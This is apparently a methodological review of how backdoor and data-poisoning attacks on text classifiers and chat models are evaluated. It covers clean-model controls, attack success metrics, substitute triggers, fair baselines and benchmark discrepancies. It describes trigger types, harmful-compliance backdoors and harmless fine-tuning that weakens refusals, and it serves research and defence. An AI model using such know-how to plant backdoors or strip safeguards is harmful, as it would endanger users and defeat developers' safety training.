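In the best-known test of this kind, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022, *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*) fine-tuned one model on clean data and another on partly poisoned data, then ran both on the same triggered test set. They examined three attacks on text classifiers: rewriting the text in another style, such as Biblical English or poetry; rewriting it with an unusual sentence structure; and inserting a rare word.

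They proposed the attack success rate difference (ASRD) to measure what the poison adds:

ASRD = |ASR(poisoned model) − ASR(clean fine-tuned model)|

Both rates use the same triggered inputs. For BERT on SST-2, a widely used set of short film reviews, the results were:

| Trigger | Clean model's ASR | Poisoned model's ASR | ASRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bible style | 79.98% | 94.70% | 14.72 points |
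| Unusual sentence structure | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 points |
| Inserted word | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 points |

The three attacks score almost equally on the poisoned models, but judging by the clean models' scores, the Bible-style rewriting seems to achieve most of its success without any poison.

The style attack looked even weaker on a hate-speech dataset. Across four styles and three types of model, ASR was 88% to 91% for the clean models and 90% to 94% for the poisoned ones. For BERT with song lyrics as the style, poisoning raised ASR from 90.75% to 90.93%. Shen and colleagues left this dataset out of their later tests of defences because the attack had hardly produced a backdoor.

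Changing the sentence structure affected clean models very differently across datasets. A clean LSTM, the older type of network that Dai and Chen used, gave the attacker's label to 47.59% of the rewritten film reviews. On offensive tweets and news topics, clean LSTM and BERT models did so for only about 4% to 6% of inputs. A clean model's score on one dataset therefore can't be used as the baseline for another.

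Shen and colleagues call an attack significantly overestimated if the clean model's ASR is more than a quarter of the poisoned model's. The sentence-structure attack on BERT barely exceeds this cut-off on the film reviews, at 25.9%. The cut-off has no special justification, so the two ASRs are more informative than whether an attack exceeds it.

Shen and colleagues give two reasons why clean models have a high ASR. First, the rewritten texts are unusual, so a model trained on normal reviews is more likely to misclassify them. A perplexity-based detector classed 21.1% of the poetry-style film reviews as unlike the training data. Second, rewriting can change the true label. If a negative review becomes positive when the software rewrites it, a model that answers "positive" is right, but its answer is counted as a successful attack. Shen and colleagues used an automatic method to find possible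 cases and then read them.

Unusual texts can explain only part of the result. A clean BERT gave the attacker's label to 79.45% of the poetry-style reviews, so even if it misclassified every unusual one, about 58 points would remain unexplained. Changed labels may not explain the rest. Gupta and colleagues asked people whether rewriting had preserved the labels of film reviews. Label consistency was 0.80 for Bible-style rewrites and 0.62 for sentence-structure rewrites. If the poetry rewrites were about as reliable as the Bible ones, changed labels would account for roughly another 20 points.

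Checking labels by hand takes some care. For *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries*, You, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) first hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who barely did better than chance even on the original reviews. They then had five computer science graduate students label 600 reviews each. Their own attack rewrites reviews with a language model and instructs it to make the test reviews negative. This instruction should prevent many label changes, but it may also make the reviews more obviously negative and so easier for a clean model to classify.

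### Later results for clean models

Two defence papers, *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) and *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023), also ran triggered inputs through a clean BERT to find how low the ASR would be if a defence worked perfectly.

| Clean BERT's ASR | Shen and colleagues | *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* | *From Shortcuts to Triggers* |
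|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, inserted word | 8.92% | 9.0% | 11.18% |
| Film reviews, sentence structure | 25.46% | 16.9% | 25.22% |
| News topics, sentence structure | 6.02% | 4.1% | 5.23% |
| Offensive tweets, inserted word | 8.24% | 32.6% | 7.11% |
| Offensive tweets, sentence structure | 3.76% | 59.0% | 5.33% |

The results for film reviews and news topics are fairly similar. For offensive tweets, one study's clean scores are several times as high as the others', although all three seem to use the same collection of about 14,000 tweets. The target label may explain the difference. In that study, the attacker's target label is "not offensive", so every offensive tweet that the clean model misses counts as a successful attack. The clean model was only 84% accurate, and it gave the target label to 32.6% of the tweets with an inserted word. If the other two studies used "offensive" as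 the target, they counted inoffensive tweets labelled as offensive, a mistake that may be much rarer. A clean score therefore applies to one combination of target label, trigger and dataset.

Neither study tested a clean model on style triggers, so neither confirms the scores of about 80%. Results from lightly poisoned models make those scores look doubtful. Gupta and colleagues poisoned 1% of the film-review data with Bible-style text, without changing any labels, and measured an ASR of only 17.0% on BERT, rising to 31.5% at 5% poison. On RoBERTa, You and colleagues got 19.1% from the same attack with 1% poison. Light poisoning shouldn't make a model less likely than a clean one to give the attacker's label, so clean models would probably have scored below 20% on these two test sets.

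The choice of test inputs may explain some of the disagreement. Gupta and colleagues counted only inputs outside the target class, while Shen and colleagues don't say whether they did. Suppose Shen and colleagues counted all inputs, half of the reviews already had the target label, and the clean model classified all of those correctly. The ASR on the other half would still have to be 60% to give 80% overall. On the hate-speech data, however, the choice could explain almost all of the disagreement. If nine in ten posts already had the target label, a clean model would score close to 90% mainly by classifying those posts correctly.

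The agreed figure of about 25% for sentence structure is reason enough to test a clean model, regardless of the 80% figure, because it changes how some results look. With 1% poison, You et al. measured an ASR on RoBERTa of 26.6% for sentence structure and 6.9% for an inserted word. Clean BERT models scored about 17% to 25% and 9% to 11% on the same trigger types. RoBERTa may differ from BERT, but these two attacks had probably taught the model very little.

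### What ASRD hides

ASRD is an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether a defended model's ASR is above or below the clean model's. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* calls the clean model's ASR a "rough lower bound", but a defended model can fall below it. With one version of the defence in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, the ASR for the sentence-structure trigger on film reviews was 14.69%, compared with 25.22% for the clean model. The ASRD is 10.5 points, but it would also be 10.5 if the defended model had scored 35.75% and kept part of its backdoor. Without the absolute value, the difference is −10.5 points in the first case and +10.5 in the second.

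A high clean score also limits how large the difference can be. When the clean model already scores 79.98%, poisoning can add at most 20.02 points. It is therefore useful to calculate what share of the remaining inputs the poison converted:

converted share = (ASRp − ASRc) ÷ (1 − ASRc)

Here ASRp is the poisoned model's ASR and ASRc the clean model's, both as fractions. Shen and colleagues don't calculate this share, but it follows from their figures:

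| Trigger, BERT | Room left by the clean model | ASRD | Converted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bible style, film reviews | 20.02 points | 14.72 points | 74% |
| Sentence structure, film reviews | 74.54 points | 72.72 points | 98% |
| Inserted word, film reviews | 91.08 points | 91.08 points | 100% |
| Lyrics style, hate speech | 9.25 points | 0.18 points | 2% |

Sentence structure looks about five times as strong as Bible style on film reviews when measured by ASRD, but only about a third stronger when measured by converted share. The attack in the last row is weak by both measures, because the poison converted almost none of the inputs that were left. When the difference is small, ASRD alone doesn't show whether the poison had little effect or had few inputs left to convert.

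The 74% is a minimum because it assumes that the poisoned model gave the attacker's label on every input where the clean model did. If it missed some of those inputs, it must have converted more of the others to reach 94.70%. Researchers who have both models' answers can avoid this assumption by counting how many inputs the poisoned model converted among those where the clean model did not give the attacker's label.

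The converted share becomes unstable when the clean ASR is very high. If the clean ASR is 98%, an increase of one point, which could easily be chance, gives a converted share of 50%. The converted share also doesn't show why the poisoned model gave the target label on inputs where the clean model already did. The poisoned model may have relied on the trigger for those inputs too.

The cause may not matter to an attacker, because a 94.70% success rate is useful however much of it comes from the rewriting. Shen and colleagues object to crediting all of it to the backdoor when part of it is an adversarial attack, which misleads a model by altering the input and needs no poison. Someone deciding what to defend needs to distinguish the two, because cleaning the training data would not stop an adversarial attack that also works on a clean model.

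### The poisoned model without the trigger

Neither control so far shows that the poisoned model's behaviour depends on the trigger, because poisoning might have changed the model's answers to all inputs. Evaluators can check for false activation by running the poisoned model on the same inputs without the trigger. *Backdoor4Good* (2026), which studies backdoors for useful purposes such as identifying who made a model, calls the rate of false activation the "trigger activation rate without trigger".

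The inputs for this test must not contain anything that resembles the trigger. For one of its test sets, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* rejected tasks that could act as a trigger on their own, such as requests to install software. Otherwise, the poisoned model might have misbehaved on some of them without the added trigger, which would have made the trigger's effect look smaller than it was.

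The untriggered inputs can also serve as a filter. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) calculates ASR only on inputs that the poisoned model classifies correctly without the trigger. This excludes mistakes that the model would have made anyway, but not the effect that the trigger would have on an unpoisoned model. For example, a clean classifier may label a review correctly but get it wrong when software rewrites it in Biblical English, and the filter would keep that review. The filter can also select different inputs for two models, which makes their ASRs harder to compare.

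### The poisoned model with a meaningless substitute trigger

A poisoned model may behave differently with the trigger only because it reacts to any unusual text in the input. To test this, the researcher replaces the trigger with a phrase that never appeared in the poison but has the same length and position and is about as unusual. If the ASR is 95% with the real trigger and 5% with the substitute, the model has learned to respond to that specific trigger. If the ASR with the substitute is 80%, most of the effect comes from having any unusual phrase in the input.

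A substitute should keep only the general form of the original trigger, whereas a near trigger keeps some of its words or meaning. The wrong pair of glasses in Chen, Liu and colleagues' face-recognition study comes close to this. Raghuram and colleagues tested parts of their trigger phrase, but a model that has learned the whole phrase can respond to part of it. Hughes and colleagues' scan of random vocabulary tokens was a better test, because nobody had planted those tokens.

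Using several substitute trigger phrases is safer than using one, because a single phrase may affect the model for reasons unrelated to the poison. Researchers should also test these phrases on the clean model, because a phrase that affects both models equally is not evidence of the poison's effect.

For a style trigger, the natural control is a rewrite by the same software in a neutral style, because rewriting changes more than the style. You et al. point out that the film reviews in SST-2 have odd spacing and missing capital letters, whereas rewriting software tends to produce normal text. They edited the rewritten reviews to match the dataset's format so that the model couldn't learn the formatting as an accidental trigger. They also had the language model rewrite texts in a "default" style, with no style specified. They treat this as another possible trigger, but it would work well as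 a control for the other styles.

### The same bad examples without a trigger

Poisoned examples contain wrong labels or harmful answers as well as a trigger, and those labels or answers alone may be enough to produce the behaviour. A researcher can test this by removing only the trigger, training another model on the modified data, and testing that model on inputs with and without the trigger.

In the invented film-review study from the start, this control would train on 100 negative reviews with the label "positive" and no trigger. The other 4,900 negative reviews in the training data would still have the right label, so the model would probably learn to ignore the mistakes. If its ASR on triggered reviews is near that of a clean model, the wrong labels can't have produced the 98% ASR by themselves. This control adds nothing for clean-label poison, because removing the trigger leaves ordinary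 examples with correct labels, and training on those gives a clean fine-tuned model.

The control is more useful for chat models, because training on harmful answers can make a model comply without a trigger. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) lists fine-tuning on a small number of harmful demonstrations as a direct route to unsafe behaviour, alongside backdoors with triggers. Suppose a model with triggered poison complies with 90% of triggered requests and 20% of untriggered ones, while a model trained on the same harmful answers without the trigger complies with 88% of both. The trigger was then hardly needed to make the model comply, but it limited most of the compliance to triggered requests, which is what a backdoor attacker wants. If the first model had also complied with 88% of untriggered requests, the poison would have removed its safeguards without creating a backdoor.

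### Harmless fine-tuning that weakens refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can undo part of this training even if every example is harmless. *Safety Offset Learning* cites Qi and colleagues (2023) for this finding and adds that the choice of harmless examples matters. It describes 2024 work in which researchers selected harmless examples that resembled harmful data, either in the model's internal representations or in the weight changes they would cause, and found that fine-tuning on them weakened safety.

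Fine-tuning examples can damage a model's safety even if they weren't selected to do so. *RefusalGuard* (2026) used standard LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found substantial losses of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though smaller than after fine-tuning on harmful data. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* also found in its own tests that entirely harmless examples can compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models.

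Researchers haven't settled on why fine-tuning makes models less safe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists three earlier explanations: a few unusual training examples that conflict with safety, aggressive training settings, and the shape of the loss around the model's weights. It argues instead that fine-tuning disrupts an internal mechanism that directs harmful requests towards a refusal. Until the cause is clearer, a safety study needs a clean control trained on the same harmless examples and with the same settings as the poisoned model, since either could affect how much safety is lost.

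The original model refuses almost every harmful request, so it is a poor baseline for safety. The term "attack success rate" (ASR) adds to the confusion, because *When Safety Routing Breaks* defines it as the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe response, with no trigger involved. An ASR of 20% in that paper describes a general loss of safety and can't be compared with the ASR of a backdoor.

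Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse too much. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* uses the term "safety alignment drift" for changes in either direction that need no trigger, and notes that one attack can cause both drift and a backdoor. If a backdoor's target output is a refusal, a study has to allow for the extra refusals that clean fine-tuning can cause, as it did in Souly and colleagues' model.

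### Two models, with and without the trigger

Testing both the clean and the poisoned model with and without the trigger makes it possible to separate the main effects. In this invented example, a researcher gives both models the same harmful requests and records how often they comply:

| | Without trigger | With trigger | Effect of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuned model | 6% | 10% | 4 points |
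| Poisoned model | 20% | 90% | 70 points |
| Effect of the poison | 14 points | 80 points | 66 points |

The ASR is 90%, which is how often the attacker succeeds. The ASRD is 80 points, from 90 − 10. The trigger effect within the poisoned model is 70 points, from 90 − 20. The difference in differences compares the trigger's effect on the two models:

(90 − 20) − (10 − 6) = 66 points

These 66 points are the best estimate of the backdoor's effect, because they appear only when the model is poisoned and the input has the trigger. The ASRD is 14 points larger because poisoning also made the model comply more often without the trigger. The within-model effect is 4 points larger than the 66 because the trigger slightly increases compliance even in a clean model. The 90% is the sum of four parts: 6 points of compliance that need neither poison nor trigger, 4 from the trigger alone, 14 from the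 poison alone, and 66 from the two together.

Part of the 6% may be due to fine-tuning. If the original model complied with 1% of the untriggered requests, harmless fine-tuning accounts for the other 5 points. A study that used the original model as its only control would attribute those 5 points to the poison.

A researcher who claims to have planted a backdoor needs the 66-point figure, but a company measuring the poison's harm should count all of its effects, including the 14 points that affect every user.

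The difference in differences has a ceiling too. Suppose another poisoned model complies with 60% of untriggered requests and 95% of triggered ones. Its ASRD is 85 points, higher than before, but its difference in differences is only 31. This attack did more damage, but its backdoor is much less selective. The trigger still raised compliance by 35 of a possible 40 points, so the low figure doesn't mean that the model barely responds to it. Readers can see this only if the paper gives all four percentages.

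The 66-point difference also includes the errors in the four measured rates used to calculate it, so its confidence interval is wider than that of the ASR alone. A judge that makes different mistakes on the two models can create a difference where none exists. Testing a substitute trigger could also change the interpretation. If a meaningless phrase made the poisoned model comply with 75% of the requests, only 15 points of that model's 70-point difference would depend on the attacker's trigger.

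## Which other attacks should a new attack be compared with?

A control shows whether the poison caused the behaviour, but not whether a simpler attack would have worked as well. Suppose a new attack has an attack success rate (ASR) of 97% and the clean fine-tuned model scores 5%. This difference shows that the poison created a backdoor. But if inserting one rare word gives 98% on the same model with the same amount of poison, the new attack does not improve ASR. It may have other merits, such as a trigger that is harder to spot, but the researcher has to measure them.

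### The usual reference attacks for text

Studies of text classifiers mostly compare new attacks with four older ones: the rare-word attack, the syntactic attack (which uses an unusual sentence structure), the style attack and the sentence attack (which inserts a neutral sentence, as Dai and Chen did). Shen and colleagues ran the first three on clean models.

Li, Zeng and colleagues describe a trade-off between insertion and rewriting. Inserted words tend to give a higher ASR but leave ungrammatical text, while rewritten text reads naturally but is a weaker trigger. A new attack can look strong if it is compared only with rewriting attacks, or fluent if it is compared only with insertion attacks, so it is safer to include at least one of each. Results for rewriting attacks should include the attack success rate difference (ASRD) as well as ASR, because rewritten text can cause errors even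 in a clean model.

Some new methods change which examples the attacker poisons but not the trigger. The simplest baseline for these is random choice, with the same trigger and poison count, repeated over several random draws. Li, Zeng and colleagues report that a selection method from image research did hardly better than random choice on fine-tuned text models. The method looks for examples that the model learns and then forgets, and the model has few chances to forget anything in a fine-tuning run of two to four epochs.

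Their own method ranks examples by a similarity score. Examples from one end of the ranking gave a higher ASR than random ones in the dirty-label setting, while examples from the other end did so in the clean-label setting. A selection method tested under one labelling rule may therefore be worse than random choice under the other.

### What has to be equal

A comparison between two attacks is informative only if the attacks differ in the method and in little else.

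| What to match | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Access | An attacker who chooses the loss and learning rate can install triggers that poisoned data alone would not |
| Poison count and dataset size | Two attacks can change places as either one grows |
| Labelling rule | Clean-label attacks typically need more poison |
| Trigger length or size | A longer or more visible trigger is often easier to learn |
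| Model | An attack can work on one model and fail on another of similar size |
| Training budget | Extra epochs can make the same poison work better |
| Tuning effort | An attack with carefully chosen settings can beat a better one run with defaults |

Researchers naturally spend more time tuning their own attack than the attacks they compare it with, and this difference is easy to overlook. Li, Zeng and colleagues search for an effective trigger word, while the rare-word attack they compare it with uses an arbitrary one. This isn't unfair in itself, because the search is part of their contribution, but the gap might be smaller if they also tried several rare words and kept the best. A researcher can give every attack the same number of trial runs and report that number.

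The same study shows why scores from different labelling rules don't belong in one ranking. In its comparison of clean accuracy, it poisons 0.3% of the training data in the dirty-label setting and 3% in the clean-label setting. On its three datasets, those rates give the following poison counts:

| Dataset | Training examples | Dirty-label poison (0.3%) | Clean-label poison (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
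| Film reviews (SST-2) | 6,920 | about 21 | about 208 |
| News topics (AG News) | 120,000 | 360 | 3,600 |
| Abusive tweets (HSOL) | 5,823 | about 17 | about 175 |

All six attacks in the study get the same amount of poison within a setting, so comparing them there is fair. If a clean-label attack scored 95% on the film reviews at these rates and a dirty-label attack scored 90%, neither would be clearly better. The clean-label attack used ten times as much poison and might not have worked at all with the dirty-label attack's 21 examples, but it also worked under a tighter restriction. Clean accuracy wouldn't separate them, since it was between 90.0% and 91.3% for every attack in both settings.

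One way to handle this is to run a simple reference attack under both rules and compare each new attack with the reference result under the same rule. Another is to plot dose-response curves and compare how much poison each attack needs to reach a given ASR.

### Image attacks under equal conditions

In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested published attacks under equal conditions. They began with four clean-label attacks on image classifiers. Feature Collision and Convex Polytope have no trigger and are meant to make the model misclassify one chosen image. The other two, Clean-Label Backdoor and Hidden Trigger Backdoor, use a small patch as the trigger.

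The original papers tested these attacks on different networks, with different training methods and different limits on how much the attacker could alter an image. The Convex Polytope paper compared its attack, which strictly limited changes, with a version of Feature Collision that only penalised large ones. Some of the supposedly clean images were visibly distorted, and one poisoned image of a cat was unrecognisable.

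Schwarzschild and colleagues first recreated each attack's original set-up, then changed one condition at a time. Most of the figures are success rates over 100 trials.

| Condition | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-Label Backdoor | Hidden Trigger Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recreated original set-up | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Usual optimiser, with data augmentation | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
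| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Smaller changes to the poisoned images | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Pretraining on a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Network unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

Data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly flipping and cropping training images, weakened every attack by at least 41 points when combined with the most common optimiser. The study's main text gives 19% rather than 12% for Convex Polytope in this test, but either is a large drop from 88%. Two of the unchanged figures don't show robustness, because Convex Polytope's original set-up already used ResNet-18 and Clean-Label Backdoor's already used a network unknown to the attacker.

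No attack was the most fragile under every change. For example, Feature Collision almost stopped working on ResNet-18, but kept more of its success than the others when the victim used augmentation. Comparing a new attack with an existing one under a single changed condition could therefore favour either one.

Hidden Trigger Backdoor also succeeded more often with larger patches, in 20% of trials with a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, 33% with 5 by 5 and 69% with 8 by 8. The original Clean-Label Backdoor experiments used 3 by 3 patches and the original Hidden Trigger Backdoor experiments used 8 by 8, so comparing their published results would have given Hidden Trigger Backdoor a large advantage.

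Holding the poisoning rate constant didn't make comparisons fair either. With 1% of the data poisoned, increasing the dataset from 500 images to 50,000 lowered Convex Polytope's success rate from 100% to 26% and raised Clean-Label Backdoor's from 6% to 92%. The ranking of these two attacks therefore depends on the size of the dataset a study uses.

For their final benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues fixed the datasets, the networks, the training procedure, the largest permitted change to an image and the size of the patch. They tested all attacks on the same randomly selected target images. They also added a newer attack, Bullseye Polytope. In the version closest to fine-tuning, the victim takes a network pretrained on one dataset, freezes it, and trains a new final layer on 2,500 images from another dataset, 25 of which are poisoned.

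| Attack | Attacker knows the network | Attacker doesn't know the network |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 22% | 7% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 5% | 6.5% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 10% | 9.5% |

The appendix gives somewhat lower figures for every attack except Bullseye Polytope, but no attack reaches 10% against an unknown network in either version. The attacks with the lowest scores may have had no effect. Clean networks trained this way were about 80% accurate, so if their errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, they would give any particular wrong label about 2% of the time. The benchmark doesn't report the actual rate, and with 100 trials a score of 5% is hard to distinguish from 2%.

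The ranking also depends on the amount of poison. With 25 poisoned images, Convex Polytope led Feature Collision by 33% to 22%, a gap that could be due to chance. With 250, Feature Collision led by 93% to 49%. On a second dataset, Feature Collision led by 49% to 14% even at the benchmark's standard amount of poison.

These were small image networks and the attacks are now old, so we can learn little about language models from the figures. The experiment is still a good template, in which a researcher first recreates the published result and then changes one condition at a time. If she skips the first step, a low score could mean that she implemented the rival attack badly.

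### Two benchmarks for language models

*BACKDOORLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes as one of the first for backdoors in large language models. *ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger one. Both also include attacks that don't involve fine-tuning. Neither covers poisoned preference tuning, but PoisonBench does.

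| | BackdoorLLM | ELBA-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks through fine-tuning | Five, which differ mainly in the trigger | Seven |
| Other attacks | Three, through edited weights, internal activity or prompts | Five, through prompts or retrieved documents |
| Models | Six by its own count, all open | 12 by its own count, some closed |
| Experiments | Over 200 | Over 1,300 |
| Main metrics | ASR with and without the trigger | ASR, clean accuracy, false trigger rate, changes in perplexity and meaning |
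| Controls | Original model with and without the trigger | Inputs with false triggers |
| Defences tested | Seven | None |
| Main gaps | No clean fine-tuned model, no clean accuracy for the poisoning attacks | No clean fine-tuned model in the main results |

Neither includes the syntactic or style attack. The models, which include Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral 7B and GPT-4, are also now old.

BackdoorLLM and ELBA-Bench both include BadNets, an image attack adapted to text by using one inserted word as the trigger. Both test it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the SST-2 film reviews, but BackdoorLLM reports an ASR of 100% and ELBA-Bench reports 51.5%.

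The lower figure probably means that the model learned no backdoor. On the same model, ELBA-Bench also reports an ASR for BadNets of 54.0% on spam messages (2 classes), 27.4% on news topics (4 classes) and 7.9% on encyclopaedia topics (14 classes). If ELBA-Bench counts all triggered inputs and its classes are equal in size, an accurate model that ignored the trigger would score about 50%, 25% and 7%, which is close to the reported scores. BadNets reached 99% on another dataset of tweets and 80.5% on one of emotions, so ELBA-Bench's version of the attack can work.

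Two competent teams can therefore get a perfect backdoor and a failed one from an attack with the same name, on the same model and dataset. Results also differed for harmful requests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, an attack that uses a topic phrase as its trigger had an ASR of 82% in BackdoorLLM and 15% in ELBA-Bench. A researcher needs to run the existing attack herself rather than copy a published figure, because a new attack with an ASR of 80% would easily beat the ELBA-Bench result but narrowly lose to the BackdoorLLM one.

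The extra metrics in ELBA-Bench show that a high ASR can be misleading. With Llama-2-13B-Chat as the spam classifier, five of the seven fine-tuning attacks had an ASR of 100%. Clean accuracy was 93% after one of these five attacks but between 50% and 57.5% after the other four, about what a model would score on a balanced test by always giving the attacker's label. Those four seem to have ruined the classifier without creating a useful backdoor.

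The false trigger rate shows differences between attacks that ASR doesn't. On a dataset of tweets, one attack that spreads its trigger over several words had an ASR of 100% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but false triggers activated its backdoor 99% of the time. Another attack had an ASR of 88% and a false trigger rate of 9%. The first attack ranks higher by ASR alone, even though its backdoor is hardly selective.

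BackdoorLLM's comparison with the original model is useful, but it can't replace a clean fine-tuned one. These are its averages for five attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests:

| Model | Original, with trigger | Poisoned, without trigger | Poisoned, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 26% | 33% | 84% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 16% | 10% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 83% | 58% | 89% |

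The ASR is similar on all three models, but the original Mistral already complied with 83% of the triggered requests. Poisoned fine-tuning also made Mistral refuse more often when the trigger was absent, probably because the training data paired untriggered harmful requests with refusals. A control model fine-tuned on the same refusals might have complied with far fewer than 83% of the triggered requests, so the poison could have raised Mistral's compliance by anywhere from about 6 percentage points to 30 or more.

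The baseline for the two Llama models is also uncertain. The original models' scores, with and without the trigger, are all multiples of 1/19, which suggests a test on about 19 requests. A score of 26%, or 5 successes out of 19, has a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 49%.

Compliance with harmful requests is a poor task for ranking these attacks. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the five attacks scored between 82% and 88%, too close to separate with a test set of around a hundred requests. The benchmark used 400 poisoned examples alongside 400 refusals and trained for five epochs, which may have been enough for any trigger to work. When the task was to change the sentiment of the model's answers, the same attacks on the same model scored between 5% and 65%.

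BackdoorLLM's table of defence results appears to contain a copying error. It gives an average ASR of 96% for undefended attacks on harmful requests, but the figures for these attacks are identical to the sentiment-classification results for the same model. The correct average appears to be 84%. Five of the six defences left the ASR between 83% and 86%, so they had little or no effect. Compared with the 96% figure, they would seem to have reduced it by at least 10 points. The sixth, CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words as the model writes, reduced the ASR to 42%.

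### Old attacks on newer models

A reference attack can also become obsolete. Weight editing installs a backdoor by changing selected weights directly. BackdoorLLM tested the best-known weight-editing attack, BadEdit, on older and newer models. The table gives BadEdit's ASR on film reviews, with the rate without the trigger in brackets. The prompts contained no solved examples or a few.

| Model | No solved examples | A few solved examples |
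|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 99.5% (58.9%) | 98.6% (49.7%) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 88.6% (51.0%) | 65.5% (56.9%) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 60.7% (48.1%) | 71.1% (48.0%) |

Li, Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to size, arguing that larger models have more redundant weights and so are harder to edit precisely. But Llama 3 is barely larger than Llama 2, and which of the two resisted better depended on the prompt. The models also differ in age, architecture and training. A lack of tuning is another possible cause, because the benchmark kept the settings from the original study, including which layers to edit, and that study had used GPT-2. The researchers did tune an attack on the models' internal activity, searching for the best strength on each model.

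*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (May 2026) used the same models, hardware and evaluation procedure to test representative attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning. It found that weight-editing attacks that had succeeded on earlier models were weaker on modern open ones. A new attack that outperforms only weight editing on a recent model may therefore have been compared with a weak baseline.

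The evaluation also found that an attack's effectiveness depended heavily on the model and didn't rise or fall steadily with size. BackdoorLLM had reported that larger models were more resistant to weight editing but more vulnerable to an attack that plants a false reasoning step through the prompt. The greater vulnerability is partly a result of the metric. On school mathematics problems, the attack's success rate rose from 9% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 39% on the 70-billion one. But the attacker's answer is calculated from the correct answer, so a model that can't solve the problem can't produce it. The share of responses that contained the false step rose less, from 83% to 95%.

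Cross-lingual transfer, in which poison in one language also makes the backdoor work in others, was the 2026 evaluation's clearest negative result. It failed completely on the models tested, which had between 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. Earlier work had reported almost perfect transfer on larger models.

This doesn't refute the earlier claim, because small models may connect their languages less closely, so the attack could fail on them and still work on a larger model. Effectiveness didn't change steadily with size, so nobody can extrapolate from 4 billion parameters to 70 billion. To settle the question, researchers would have to use the same poison and training procedure on small and large models from one family, and confirm that the backdoor works in the poisoned language on each. If it fails in that language, the model hasn't learned a backdoor that could transfer to others.

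Because older attacks have weakened, a defence tested only against weight editing on a modern model might appear to work only because the attack would have failed anyway. The evaluation paired attacks with defences from different stages of fine-tuning and found that a defence built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. A defence's effectiveness also depended on the model's architecture and on whether the model had already had safety training.
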